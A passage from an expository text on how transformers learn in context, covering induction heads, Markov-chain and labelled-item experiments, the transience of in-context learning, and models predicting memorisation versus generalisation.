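Here cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i in the prompt, Nᵢ is the total number of transitions from i, and k is the number of symbols. In the example, A gets 1/6, B gets 3/6 and C gets 2/6.

A cruder method ignores the order and uses only how often each symbol occurs. The prompt has four As, three Bs and one C, so this method gives A a probability of 1/2, B 3/8 and C 1/8. It makes A the most likely next symbol, although A never follows A in the prompt. Researchers call single-symbol statistics unigrams and pair statistics bigrams.

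*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) turned this problem into a test of in-context learning by drawing a new chain for every training sequence. Memorizing one chain's probabilities doesn't help predict the next sequence, so the network has to estimate each chain's probabilities from the prompt. The formula is not quite optimal for these sequences, because the first symbol also carries a little information about the chain, but the difference becomes negligible in long prompts.

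### How an induction head works

A transformer can count pairs with two attention layers of one head each. For the prompt A B A C A B B A, the steps are as follows.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at every position attends to the position before it and copies that symbol into a separate part of the vector. The C in fourth place then carries the information that an A came before it.
2. In the second layer, the final A attends to all positions that carry an A as their preceding symbol. These are the second, fourth and sixth positions, which contain B, C and B.
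3. The second head averages the symbols at these positions, which gives B a weight of 2/3 and C a weight of 1/3.

The second head is an induction head that averages over all earlier matches instead of copying from one of them. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. The average gives the raw frequencies without the pseudo-counts, so it too approaches the optimum as the prompt gets longer.

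In a one-layer network, the fourth position contains only its own symbol, C, when attention compares it with the final A, so the network has no direct way to find the symbols that followed an A. In Edelman and colleagues' experiments, one-layer transformers never progressed beyond single-symbol statistics, even with eight times as much training.

### Induction heads in language models

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and increase the predicted probability that it comes next. Because the tokens are random, a network cannot do this by recalling its training data. In ordinary text, such a head would favour "sat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The definition does not specify how the head works or what else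 it does. They suggest that similar heads also match tokens that are alike but not identical, and that such heads could account for most in-context learning in large models.

Researchers examined 34 transformers throughout training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly during a short period early in training. In the same period, the loss curve showed a small bump and the models gained most of their in-context learning ability, measured as the fall in loss from early to late tokens in the context. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts this period at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens.

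The heads and the improvement appeared at the same time, but some other change could have produced both. Olsson and colleagues therefore also switched off individual heads in trained models, more than 50,000 times in all, and found that small models lost much of their in-context learning without their induction heads. This shows that a finished model needs the heads, though as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, it doesn't show that the ability developed because the heads formed.

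A second intervention addressed that question by changing the architecture to affect whether and when induction heads could form. With the change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models showed the abrupt improvement earlier than they did without it. This is stronger evidence, although the change might also help other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence as follows.

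| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The claim about most in-context learning in large models is thus the least certain, and it uses the term in its broad sense. Later research attributes learning from worked examples more to other heads, called function-vector heads.

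The timing of the change turns out to be fairly predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of weight updates before induction heads emerge is about

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences per update and C is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences, it gives only about 780 updates, but these contain about 400 million tokens. The number of parameters made no significant difference, and the formula held for models with 50 million to 7 billion. A window stated in tokens, like the one in Olsson and colleagues' models, therefore depends on the training settings.

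### Single symbols before pairs

Researchers can follow the same abrupt change in the Markov task, which has a known optimum. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of 100 symbols, mostly with two or three different symbols. During training, they compared the models' predictions with a uniform guess and with predictions based on single-symbol or pair statistics.

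The network first predicted every symbol with equal probability, but soon began to use single-symbol statistics. Its loss then hardly changed for a long time, until a second sharp drop brought it close to the Bayes-optimal predictor. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, but the second drop came at different times. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous symbol and the second layer attended to the symbols that had followed earlier matches, as in the construction above.

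When each symbol depended on the two before it, networks with three heads per layer learned the statistics of single symbols, then pairs, then triples. Networks with one head per layer did no better than predictions based on pair statistics.

Edelman and colleagues tested whether the single-symbol stage helps networks reach the pair solution or hinders them. They trained networks on two-symbol chains in which both symbols are about equally likely to repeat. Each symbol then makes up about half of a long sequence, so single-symbol statistics are of almost no use. These networks learned much faster, with no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. The researchers conclude that the simpler solution may delay the better one. However, neighbouring symbols in the changed chains also depend on each other more strongly on average, which could explain part of the gain in speed.

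A simplified model suggests how the delay arises. It has one set of weights for how far back the first layer attends and another for which symbols the second layer matches. To compute pair statistics, the first layer must attend exactly one step back and the second must match each symbol with itself.

The first step of gradient descent from uniform weights improves the second layer, where the weights that match a symbol with itself grow about four times as much as the others. But the same step pushes the first layer towards the current position instead of the previous one. If the second layer is still nearly uniform, a first layer focused on the current position just counts symbols, which is the single-symbol solution. The gradient pushes the first layer towards the previous position only after the second layer has begun to match symbols, which delays the pair solution.

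The analysis also predicts that, on the way to the solution, the first layer will develop a tendency to look back three, five or any other odd number of steps, although only looking back one step is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop in loss. This supports the simplified model, but the model spends little or no time at the single-symbol stage, where the transformers stay for a long time.

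### Four algorithms in one network

In Edelman and colleagues' task, memorizing particular chains doesn't help the model. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) instead used a fixed pool of chains, much as Raventós and colleagues had done with regression tasks. The pool contained between 4 and 2,048 chains, each over ten symbols. They trained a two-layer transformer on 512-symbol sequences, using one chain from the pool to generate each sequence.

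Park and colleagues explain the network's behaviour with four algorithms. Each uses either single-symbol or pair statistics, and either inference or retrieval. Inference estimates the probabilities from the prompt alone. Retrieval weights the stored chains by how well they fit the prompt and averages their predictions. In pair retrieval, a chain's weight is its prior probability times the product of its probabilities for every transition in the prompt. Single-symbol retrieval uses the chain's long-run symbol frequencies instead of its transition probabilities. Pair retrieval is the memorising predictor for this task, and pair inference is the generalising one.

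A pool of two equally common chains shows how the algorithms differ. Chain 1 moves from A to B, from B to A and from C to A with probability 0.6 each. Chain 2 repeats the current symbol with probability 0.6. All other transitions have probability 0.2. For the prompt A B A C A B B A, the transitions make chain 1 more probable than chain 2 by a factor of 81, while the symbol frequencies make it more probable by a factor of only 2.3. The algorithms predict the next symbol as follows.

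| Algorithm | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-symbol inference | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Pair inference | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Single-symbol retrieval | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Pair retrieval | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Two tests show which algorithm dominates in a trained network. The first shuffles the prompt, which destroys the pair statistics but keeps the symbol frequencies, so it harms only a network that relies on pairs. The second gives the network a sequence from a new chain. If the network's predictions are closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains, it is using retrieval.

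The network relied on retrieval when the pool held few chains and on inference when it held many. With enough training and chains, it also moved from using the statistics of single symbols to using those of pairs. Measured after 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as the pool grew to 64 chains, then dropped abruptly for larger pools.

Training time also mattered. With 128 chains, an induction head emerged after about 600 steps, and the errors on old and new chains both fell. Later, the error on new chains rose again, while the error on old chains did not. This appearance and later decline of in-context learning is called transience.

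To explain the decline, Park and colleagues fitted the network's predictions at each checkpoint with a weighted average of the four algorithms. The fit was almost perfect. With 64 chains, most of the weight moved from single-symbol inference to pair inference and then, after about 1,000 steps, gradually to pair retrieval. Pair retrieval takes longer to learn but has a lower training loss, so further training favours it even though it does worse on new chains. Although the fit used only chains from the pool, the fitted weights also predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall.

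A good fit to the outputs does not prove that the network contains four separate computations, but some evidence from inside the network also suggests separate computations. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training chains from neurons in the feed-forward layers when the network relied on pair retrieval, but not when it relied on pair inference. They call this evidence preliminary.

The boundaries between the algorithms also depend on the design of the network and the data. Making the internal vectors four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for pair inference sixteenfold, to 1,024, probably because a larger network can store chains more easily. With only two symbols, pair inference almost never dominated, even with 2,048 chains. Such a chain has only two free probabilities, so a pool of that size contains a close match for almost any new chain, and retrieval works nearly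 as well as inference. Park and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to make claims about in-context learning that hold in every setting. Theorists have since tried to predict from the training conditions which kind of solution will dominate.

### Simple and complex explanations of a prompt

A network may also have to infer a chain's order, the number of previous symbols on which each symbol depends. An order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols make no difference, so an order-3 rule can explain its sequences equally well. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on a mixture of order-1 and order-3 chains, with new chains throughout. The trained network used pair statistics for sequences from order-1 chains and four-symbol statistics for those from order-3 chains.

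A Bayes-optimal predictor would do the same. As with Wakayama and Suzuki's two families of functions, it weights the two orders by how probable each makes the prompt. For a prompt of length T with V symbols, the logarithm of that probability is approximately

log P(prompt | order s) ≈ fit − ½ Vˢ(V − 1) log T

The fit is the log-probability of the prompt under the transition frequencies counted in it. The second term penalises the number of free probabilities in the chain. With 3 symbols and a prompt of length 300, the penalty is about 17 for order 1 and 154 for order 3. When the true order is 1, the order-3 chain still fits slightly better by chance, but typically only by about 24, far less than the difference of 137 in the penalties. When the true order is 3, the order-3 chain's advantage in fit grows in proportion to the prompt length T, while the penalty grows only with log T, so the order-3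 chain scores higher once the prompt is long enough.

This preference for simplicity has a different cause from the single-symbol stage early in training. In that stage, the network predicts poorly because it has not yet moved past the single-symbol solution, whereas using order 1 for an order-1 sequence gives the best predictions.

Deora and colleagues found a similar result in regression. They mixed tasks that used all the input coordinates with simpler tasks that used only the first half. When a prompt came from a simpler task and had enough examples to determine half of the coefficients but not all of them, both kinds of solution fit it exactly. The network's predictions were much closer to the simpler solution.

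The preference for simple explanations disappeared in networks trained only on the complex tasks. A network trained on order-3 chains alone still used order-3 statistics when the sequence came from an order-1 chain. Transformers therefore do not have this preference automatically, and in these experiments it came from the mixture of training tasks. The mixture also limited what a network could do. A network trained on orders 1 and 3 treated order-4 sequences as if they had order 3, and it did not clearly adopt any one rule on order-2 sequences.

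Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on strings of five to seven bits, using one rule that copied the first bit and another that took the majority of three bits. When the examples fitted both rules, GPT-4 mostly followed the first-bit rule on a query where the rules disagreed. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule. The result matches the theory, but the test used 50 prompts and a single pair of rules, so the result could also reflect special attention to the first bit or how common copying is in text.

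### Sudden and gradual onset of copying

Induction heads appear abruptly in training, but abruptness alone does not establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) mathematically derive a phase transition for the previous-token head, which is the first half of the induction mechanism. Their network has a single attention layer and must output the previous token at each position of a random sequence.

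The theory gives the probability of each attention pattern, given the training data and a prior on the weights. The problem reduces to two quantities, how strongly the layer attends to all positions equally and how strongly it attends to the previous position. The theory then gives the most probable combination of the two for each number of training sequences.

Softmax attention weights must sum to one, so more attention to the previous token means less to the others. The theory has two competing solutions, uniform attention and copying. Uniform attention is more probable with few training sequences, but at about 300 sequences the most probable solution switches abruptly to copying. Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition, as when water boils.

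Linear attention changes in two stages. At first the layer does not use the context. Uniform attention then grows continuously from zero, which is a second-order transition. The theory predicts this transition at about 23 sequences, while Lavie and colleagues found it at about 100 in their experiments. After that, the layer shifts gradually from uniform attention to copying, with no second transition. For sequences of length L with V different tokens, the data needed for copying grow roughly as L(log L)² with softmax attention and as L^1.5 V^0.5 with linear attention.

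Networks trained in the usual way followed the predicted patterns closely. For linear attention, though, Lavie and colleagues trained several networks at each training set size and reported only those that reached the best solution. Linear and softmax attention differ here in whether the change is sudden, which is another reason for caution about using linear attention as a stand-in for softmax.

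Lavie and colleagues infer that copying in softmax transformers begins without advance warning in any observable quantity. But their theory compares finished networks trained on different amounts of data, whereas Olsson and colleagues observed a sudden change within one training run. Warning signs may appear during a run, such as the odd-step pattern that Edelman and colleagues saw before the second drop in loss. The theory also leaves out the matching head in the second layer, and Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer network as the natural next step.

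### What Markov chains leave out of language

These tasks use between two and ten symbols, while the language models that Aoyama and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. With ten symbols and a prompt of 512 symbols, each one occurs about 50 times on average, so a network can estimate the transitions from the prompt alone. In a text of that length, most pairs of words occur once or not at all. A language model therefore has to combine the few repetitions in the prompt with what it learned about the language in training.

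In Edelman and colleagues' task, the probabilities change completely from one sequence to the next, so probabilities learned from earlier sequences don't help. Aoyama and colleagues object that successive batches of real text are unlikely to differ so much. The task is designed to reward induction heads, so it cannot explain why models trained on ordinary text develop them.

Aoyama and colleagues studied how training text affects the formation of induction heads. They varied the share of training passages with repeated token pairs and found that more repetition made induction heads stronger but did not significantly change when they emerged. No induction heads formed when only 30 per cent of the passages had repeated pairs, or when the models were trained on ordinary text with a context of 16 tokens or shorter. In experiments with artificial data, formation depended mostly on how often pairs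 recurred and how reliably the same second token followed the first. Close to the boundary between forming and not forming, other properties also mattered, including how unequal the token frequencies were.

A chain of fixed order also lacks grammar, which lets a word depend on another many words earlier, and has no words with similar meanings. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models use approximate matching, which depends on such similarities, so a task with unrelated symbols cannot test for it. Random formal languages restore some of the grammatical structure.

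## Labelled items: learning from the prompt against learning in the weights

In Edelman and colleagues' Markov task, the probabilities change with every sequence, whereas most words mean much the same in every text. A language model can therefore learn a word's meaning in training and also look for clues to it in the prompt. To study how a network comes to rely on one or the other, researchers use sequences of labelled items. Each prompt lists several items with their labels and ends with a query item, whose label the network must predict. An item keeps its label throughout training, so the network can memorise the label, as an ordinary image classifier would. In most sequences the prompt also contains another example of the query's class, so the network can copy the label from that example.

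### Test sequences with changed labels

Both routes give the right answer in training, so only unusual test sequences can distinguish them. Suppose the character X always had the label 23 in training, and Y always had 24.

| Sequence | Pairs in the prompt | Query | Answer from the prompt | Answer from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 23, Y 24 | X | 23 | 23 |
| New labels | X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 | 23 |
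| Swapped labels | X 24, Y 23 | X | 24 | 23 |
| Query class absent | A 7, B 5 | X | none | 23 |

In the new-label test, experimenters usually compare only the network's scores for the two labels in the prompt, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. They can also use characters that never appeared in training, for which the weights contain no answer. A related test in *Dual Process Learning* (2024) replaces a word's vector with a random one, which removes whatever the network had stored about that word.

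The swapped-label test measures whether a network relies on the prompt or on its weights when the two give different labels. A network that always answers 23 relies on its weights in this test, but it may still be able to read labels from the prompt.

### Training data that favour the prompt

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer for 500,000 steps on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each prompt had eight labelled drawings and a query. In the sequences they call bursty, the query's character appeared three times in the prompt. A second character also appeared three times, so the model could not succeed by choosing the most frequent label. The other sequences contained random characters. Natural text is also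 bursty, since a rare name that occurs once in an article is likely to occur again.

As the share of bursty sequences grew, the network learned better from the prompt and memorised less. With the share fixed at 90 per cent, raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. Adding rotated and mirrored drawings brought the number of classes to 12,800 and strengthened learning from the prompt further. However, some characters look the same after rotation and so had several labels, which Chan and colleagues found also favours learning from the prompt. More variation among the drawings of a class favours it too. Variation made both kinds of learning harder, but it hampered memorising more.

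In most of these experiments, a network learned one route at the expense of the other. Language models clearly do both, and the frequency of the classes affected whether a network did too. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the class of rank r has probability proportional to 1/r^α, with α close to 1. With 12,800 classes, the ten most common make up 0.08 per cent of all items at α = 0, 29 per cent at α = 1 and 94 per cent at α = 2. At α = 0, the network used only the prompt. At high α, it memorised the common classes and lost the ability to learn from the prompt. It did both well only at α = 1, and even then it memorised just the common classes. Accuracy on the rest stayed at chance for every α.

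Chan and colleagues call the match with natural language a coincidence and expect the best value of α to depend on the training set-up. The two-label score also overstates how capable the α = 1 network was. It did worse when every label counted as a possible answer, because it often gave a label that was not in the prompt.

Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never learned from the prompt when trained on the same data with any of the 15 training settings tried for each design. So neither the transformer architecture nor the data was enough on its own.

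### The sudden drop in loss

The 12-layer network is too complicated to analyze in detail how it learns to use the prompt. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) reproduced the effects of the training data in a network with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a small classifier. Reddy replaced the drawings with random vectors with added noise. The classes shared 32 labels, and each prompt had eight item-label pairs.

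Accuracy on new classes first rose slowly and then jumped to nearly 100 per cent. During the slow phase, the network learned to pick one of the eight labels in the prompt at random, which raises accuracy from 1/32 towards 1/8. When accuracy jumped, the attention patterns of an induction head appeared in the two layers. A reduced model with only two attention parameters and a classifier reproduced the jump and the effects of the training data.

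Reddy explains the jump with three quantities that all start at zero. Let a be the strength with which a label attends to the item before it, b the strength with which the query looks for a matching item, and c the classifier's ability to tell labels apart. With N pairs in the prompt, the correct label's advantage over the other labels in the prompt is

c (e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N), with y = b e^a/(e^a + N)

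Changing b has no effect on the loss while c is zero, and changing a has none while b is zero. Gradient descent therefore has to raise c first. After that, progress in either attention layer makes the other layer's weights more effective, so the loss drops suddenly. For example, with eight pairs, the query gives the correct label 56 per cent of its attention when y = 3. Reaching y = 3 requires b = 27 if a is still zero, but only b = 3.4 once a has reached 4.

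The crude strategy of guessing among the labels in the prompt raises c. To test this, Reddy used only eight labels and put all of them in every prompt, so that this strategy gave no advantage. Only two of six runs of the reduced model then learned to use the prompt properly, and the other four settled slowly on a worse solution. The full network was also unreliable in this condition. The formula leaves out the noise from the items and the randomness of training, but this experiment supports its main prediction.

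The plateau before the jump is much longer for longer prompts. In a similar task, *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that the plateau's length was proportional to V^0.79 P^2.25, where V is the number of different tokens and P is the number of pairs in the prompt. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the plateau almost five times as long.

### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, when accuracy on the new-label test was still rising in the set-up that most favoured learning from the prompt. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of training for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on that test peaked and then declined, while memorising slowly improved. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who monitored only the loss would have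 missed the decline.

Park and colleagues later saw a similar decline with a fixed pool of Markov chains, but in their task the memorising predictor had a lower loss. In Singh and colleagues' task, every training sequence was bursty, so a network could have answered all of them correctly from the prompt. They suspect that attention is too soft to match the query perfectly with an earlier example, so memorising eventually gives a slightly lower loss.

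In-context learning declined at every depth tested, and extra layers gave no consistent benefit. Using more classes raised the peak and slowed the decline. This was shown by comparing a network trained on 12,800 classes of 20 drawings with one trained on 1,600 classes of 160, both with 256,000 labelled drawings in total. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, while an exponent of 2 prevented in-context learning altogether. The decline also occurred when the items were word vectors from the LLaMA language models, in every run where in-context learning had appeared. These items are closer to language, but the task still uses labelled pairs.

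Weight decay was the most effective remedy. At moderate strengths it eliminated the decline within the training time tested, but the networks then memorised little or nothing. The decline returned when the weight-decay factor exceeded 0.0001. It continued when weight decay applied only to the attention layers, but weakened when weight decay applied only to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder. Earlier research had located stored facts in the feed-forward layers, so Singh and colleagues conclude that memorising displaces the use of the prompt.

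Results from wider networks also support this explanation, since their learning from the prompt peaked higher and declined more slowly. When the training data allowed only one way of learning, extra width consistently helped memorising but not learning from the prompt. Width may therefore help on mixed data by reducing competition for space. However, each experiment had only two random seeds, and the team offers this explanation as preliminary.

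### A race between two circuits

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, argue that the number of classes matters because of differences in learning speed, not because the network turns to the prompt when it has too much to memorise. Their task has K items, each randomly assigned one of two labels. Each prompt contains N = 100 item-label pairs, one of which always contains an exact copy of the query. Each pair forms a single token, so one attention layer is enough to find the copy and read its label. The network memorised the labels when K was far below 10,000 and used the prompt when K was far above it.

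In this theory, the network adds the scores of two independent parts, a feed-forward part that memorises labels and an attention part that copies them from the prompt. The attention part learns at a rate proportional to p/N, where p is the average probability that the feed-forward part gives to the wrong label. As the feed-forward part memorises, p falls from its initial value of 1/2, which leaves the attention part less error to learn from. If memorising finishes first, the attention part never develops.

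When memorising is impossible, learning to use the prompt takes a time of about

N √(2π) e^(−β₀)

where β₀ is the initial strength of matching between the query and similar items. The time needed to memorise K items was proportional to K^0.7 in separate experiments with feed-forward networks. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold proportional to N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. Doubling the length of the prompt should therefore raise the threshold about 2.7 times.

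The measured exponent of 1.41 counts strongly against the capacity explanation for this network, because a limit on storage alone would not depend on prompt length. The separate feed-forward networks also memorised lists of up to 50,000 items, five times the threshold. Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out that capacity matters in other networks.

Other predictions also held in the trained transformer. Since the waiting time depends exponentially on β₀, small differences in the random initial weights should have large effects. Among about 250 runs with 9,666 items, a number close to the threshold, some learned to use the prompt early and others never did, with few in between. The theory also predicts that learning from the prompt will often fail if every prompt has exactly 50 labels of each kind, and in the experiment, balanced prompts did lead to many more failures. When the numbers are unequal,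 the more frequent label in the prompt is slightly more likely to be correct, and this bias gives the attention part its first useful gradient. As in Reddy's earlier network, using the prompt crudely helps the model learn to use it precisely.

The same model can produce transience. Once the attention part works, few errors remain, so memorising becomes extremely slow but does not stop. If weight decay acts mainly on the attention part, that part eventually shrinks, because the memorised labels have made it unnecessary. Without weight decay on the attention part, in-context learning persists in this model.

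### Circuits that share a layer

A race between independent parts is only one possibility. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined what replaces in-context learning when it fades. They trained a network with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers on 12,800 Omniglot classes, with two labelled drawings per prompt. After long training, the network performed barely above chance when neither the query's class nor its label was in the prompt, so it had not simply memorised the labels.

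In a further test, the correct label appeared in the prompt next to the wrong drawing, and the network chose correctly between the two labels in 98.7 per cent of cases. It had learned which label belongs to the query, but could output that label only if it appeared in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid "context-constrained in-weights learning".

The hybrid uses the second layer of the induction head almost unchanged. In both strategies, this layer attends to a label and copies it to the output. The first layer switches from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. To confirm this, the team combined layers from different checkpoints. With the second layer fixed in its final state, the first layers from successive checkpoints reproduced the whole rise and decline of in-context learning. With the first layer fixed at one checkpoint, using later versions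 of the second layer made almost no difference.

Because the strategies share a layer, learning one can help a network learn the other. When the labels changed from prompt to prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, a new network plateaued for a long time. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had fully learned the hybrid strategy. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the test with the second layer of a network trained only on data that the hybrid alone could solve. This layer also helped, but only if they took it after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. Networks that had fully learned the hybrid never developed in-context learning when training continued on ordinary bursty data.

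A small mathematical model combines these effects. Leaving out details, its loss is

(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + competition

where E₁ is the error of in-context learning, E₂ is the error of the hybrid, and μ is an extra error that in-context learning cannot remove. Each strategy consists of three vectors, two of which are common to both. The third vector is longer for the hybrid, which makes the hybrid slower to learn, and the competition term penalises keeping both third vectors. With μ = 0.1, in-context learning appears first and later gives way to the hybrid. With μ = 0, it stays.

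This suggested a way to prevent the decline. The hybrid links the query to a fixed label, while in-context learning has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character, which may be harder. When the team put the same drawing as the query in the prompt, in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer transformer with feed-forward layers, within the training time tested. This successful prediction supports the model better than its resemblance to the original curves does, because its constants could have been chosen to produce that resemblance.

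### Choosing the route with the lower error

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, leave the circuits aside and ask which route predicts better for a given input. (Bryan Chan led this study, and Stephanie Chan the Omniglot study of 2022.) In their model, a gate combines a memorising predictor g with a predictor h that averages the labels in the prompt according to their items' similarity to the query:

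prediction = α g + (1 − α) h

The gate α can differ from input to input. For an item seen n times in training, with C possible labels, the memorising predictor's loss exceeds the minimum by about (C − 1)/2 × (ln n)/n. With ten labels, that is 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. The prompt-based predictor's loss has a floor because it always gives some weight to irrelevant labels. In an example with eight pairs, the floor is at least 0.13 if four of the labels are irrelevant, so the memorising predictor becomes the better choice after a few hundred examples. If only one label is irrelevant, the floor is at least 0.03, and the change takes more than a thousand examples. Suitable gradient-based training provably brings the gate close to the best choice in hindsight, provided that each input has its own gate value.

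On this view, the network relies on the prompt for rare classes because it was trained on too few examples of each to memorise them, and in-context learning fades as examples accumulate. In experiments with five common and five rare classes, in-context learning disappeared first for the common classes as the dataset grew, so at some sizes the same transformer used the prompt for rare classes and its weights for common ones. These experiments compared networks trained for the same number of steps on datasets of different sizes, so they do not show how one network changes as training continues.

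Bryan Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where a person lives. Before fine-tuning, the model always used the city given in the prompt, even an invented one. Afterwards, it sometimes answered with the memorised city. The test shows that a memorised answer about a particular person can override the prompt, but it does not show that the model lost its general ability to learn from prompts.

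### Predictions that conflict

In Nguyen and Reddy's equations, memorising can only delay in-context learning, so networks should learn to use the prompt fastest when there is nothing to memorise. In their 2025 experiments, Singh and colleagues found the opposite, a long plateau on such data. Task design may explain part of the difference. Nguyen and Reddy put an item and its label in one token, so their network needs only one attention layer, while the 2025 network has to coordinate two. Yet Reddy found that sequences with new classes sped up in-context learning even in his two-layer network. In the run he describes, 80 per cent of the sequences had new classes and the rest had fixed labels, so memorising may still have helped. Training his network on new classes alone would test this directly.

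The accounts also disagree about weight decay. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, in-context learning fades only with weight decay, but the networks in Singh and colleagues' 2023 study lost the ability without any. Their model fits the results of applying weight decay to separate layers, where in-context learning still faded with weight decay on the attention layers but faded less with it on the feed-forward layers. Nguyen and Reddy point out that applying the same weight decay across a large network has effects that are hard to separate, but this cannot explain why the ability fades without weight decay. In the 2025 model, the fading requires only a hybrid with a lower final error, not weight decay.

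Results also conflict on a third point, the effect of variation among items of the same class. Bryan Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning persisted when they made the items noisier, while the 2025 experiments made it persist by removing the difference between the query and its match in the prompt. But the noise experiment had only one pair in each prompt, and that pair's label was relevant 90 per cent of the time. A network could copy the label without comparing the items, so noise only made memorising harder. With two or more pairs, noise also makes it harder to find the right one. The 2023 results are consistent with both effects, because more drawings per class raised the peak of in-context learning and made its decline steeper. Repeating the noise experiment with several pairs per prompt would show which effect is larger.

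These accounts explain transience through particular circuits, learning speeds or prediction errors. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) instead attributes it to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity.

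## Predicting when a network memorises and when it generalises

A network trained on a fixed pool of tasks can nearly always lower its training loss by memorising the pool. But in the experiments on regression, Markov chains and labelled items, networks often learned the generalising predictor first, and some kept it. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues derive a formula for whether a network will resemble the memorising or the generalising predictor, given the number of tasks and the length of training. They borrow from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains a learner's behaviour as the best response to its data under its limitations.

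### Three tasks and a map

The simplest of their three tasks uses urns. Each urn has a fixed mix of 8, 12 or 16 types of ball, and the network sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next. The generalising predictor counts the balls drawn of each type and adds one to each count. The memorising predictor weights the urns from training by how likely each one makes the draws. A one-layer transformer can learn this task without an induction head and still showed transience, so the decline of an induction head cannot be the general explanation for transience.

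The regression task is the same as Raventós and colleagues' but with less noise (a variance of 0.03 instead of 0.25, for 8 coefficients). The classification task uses labelled items, following Nguyen and Reddy, but adds fresh noise each time an item appears. In this task, the memorising predictor ignores the prompt and compares the query with all the items in the training pool, while the generalising predictor compares it only with the items in the prompt.

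For each task, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on 11 pool sizes, from 4 to 4,096, for 100,000 steps. They scored each checkpoint by its relative distance from the two predictors:

relative distance = ½ [1 + (d_gen − d_mem)/d₀]

Here d_gen and d_mem are the distances from the network's outputs to those of the generalising and memorising predictors, and d₀ is the distance between the two predictors. A network that matches the generalising predictor scores 0, and one that matches the memorising predictor scores 1. With d₀ = 0.5, d_gen = 0.2 and d_mem = 0.6, the score is 0.1. A network that is equally far from both predictors scores 0.5 even if it resembles neither, so d_gen and d_mem also matter individually.

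Plotting this score against the number of training steps N and the task diversity D gives a map with two clear regions, memorising and generalising. At a fixed N, networks memorise small task pools and generalise from large ones. At an intermediate D, they generalise early in training and memorise later. The map therefore shows the task-diversity threshold and transience as two ways of crossing the same boundary.

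### Deriving the log-odds

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a choice between the two predictors by Bayes' rule. The log-odds η of memorising over generalising are then the sum of a term from the training data and a term from a prior preference.

1. After N steps, an ideal learner would have gathered evidence N × ΔL for memorising. ΔL is the average loss of the generalising predictor on the training tasks minus that of the memorising predictor.
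2. Real networks learn less and less from each further step. Their loss typically falls as L(N) ≈ L(∞) + A/N^α, where A is a constant and α sets how fast the loss falls. Adding up A/n^α over the first N steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α) when α is below 1. The effective amount of evidence is therefore γN^(1−α) instead of N, where γ is a constant.
3. The prior favours simple predictors. A predictor whose shortest possible computer program has K bits, its Kolmogorov complexity, gets a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). The exponent β allows for the difference between the length of a program and the difficulty of implementing it in a transformer.

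Together these steps give

η(N, D) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D), with ΔK(D) = (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) ln 2

The memorising predictor has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)). The formula predicts that the network will output p times the memorising prediction plus (1 − p) times the generalising one.

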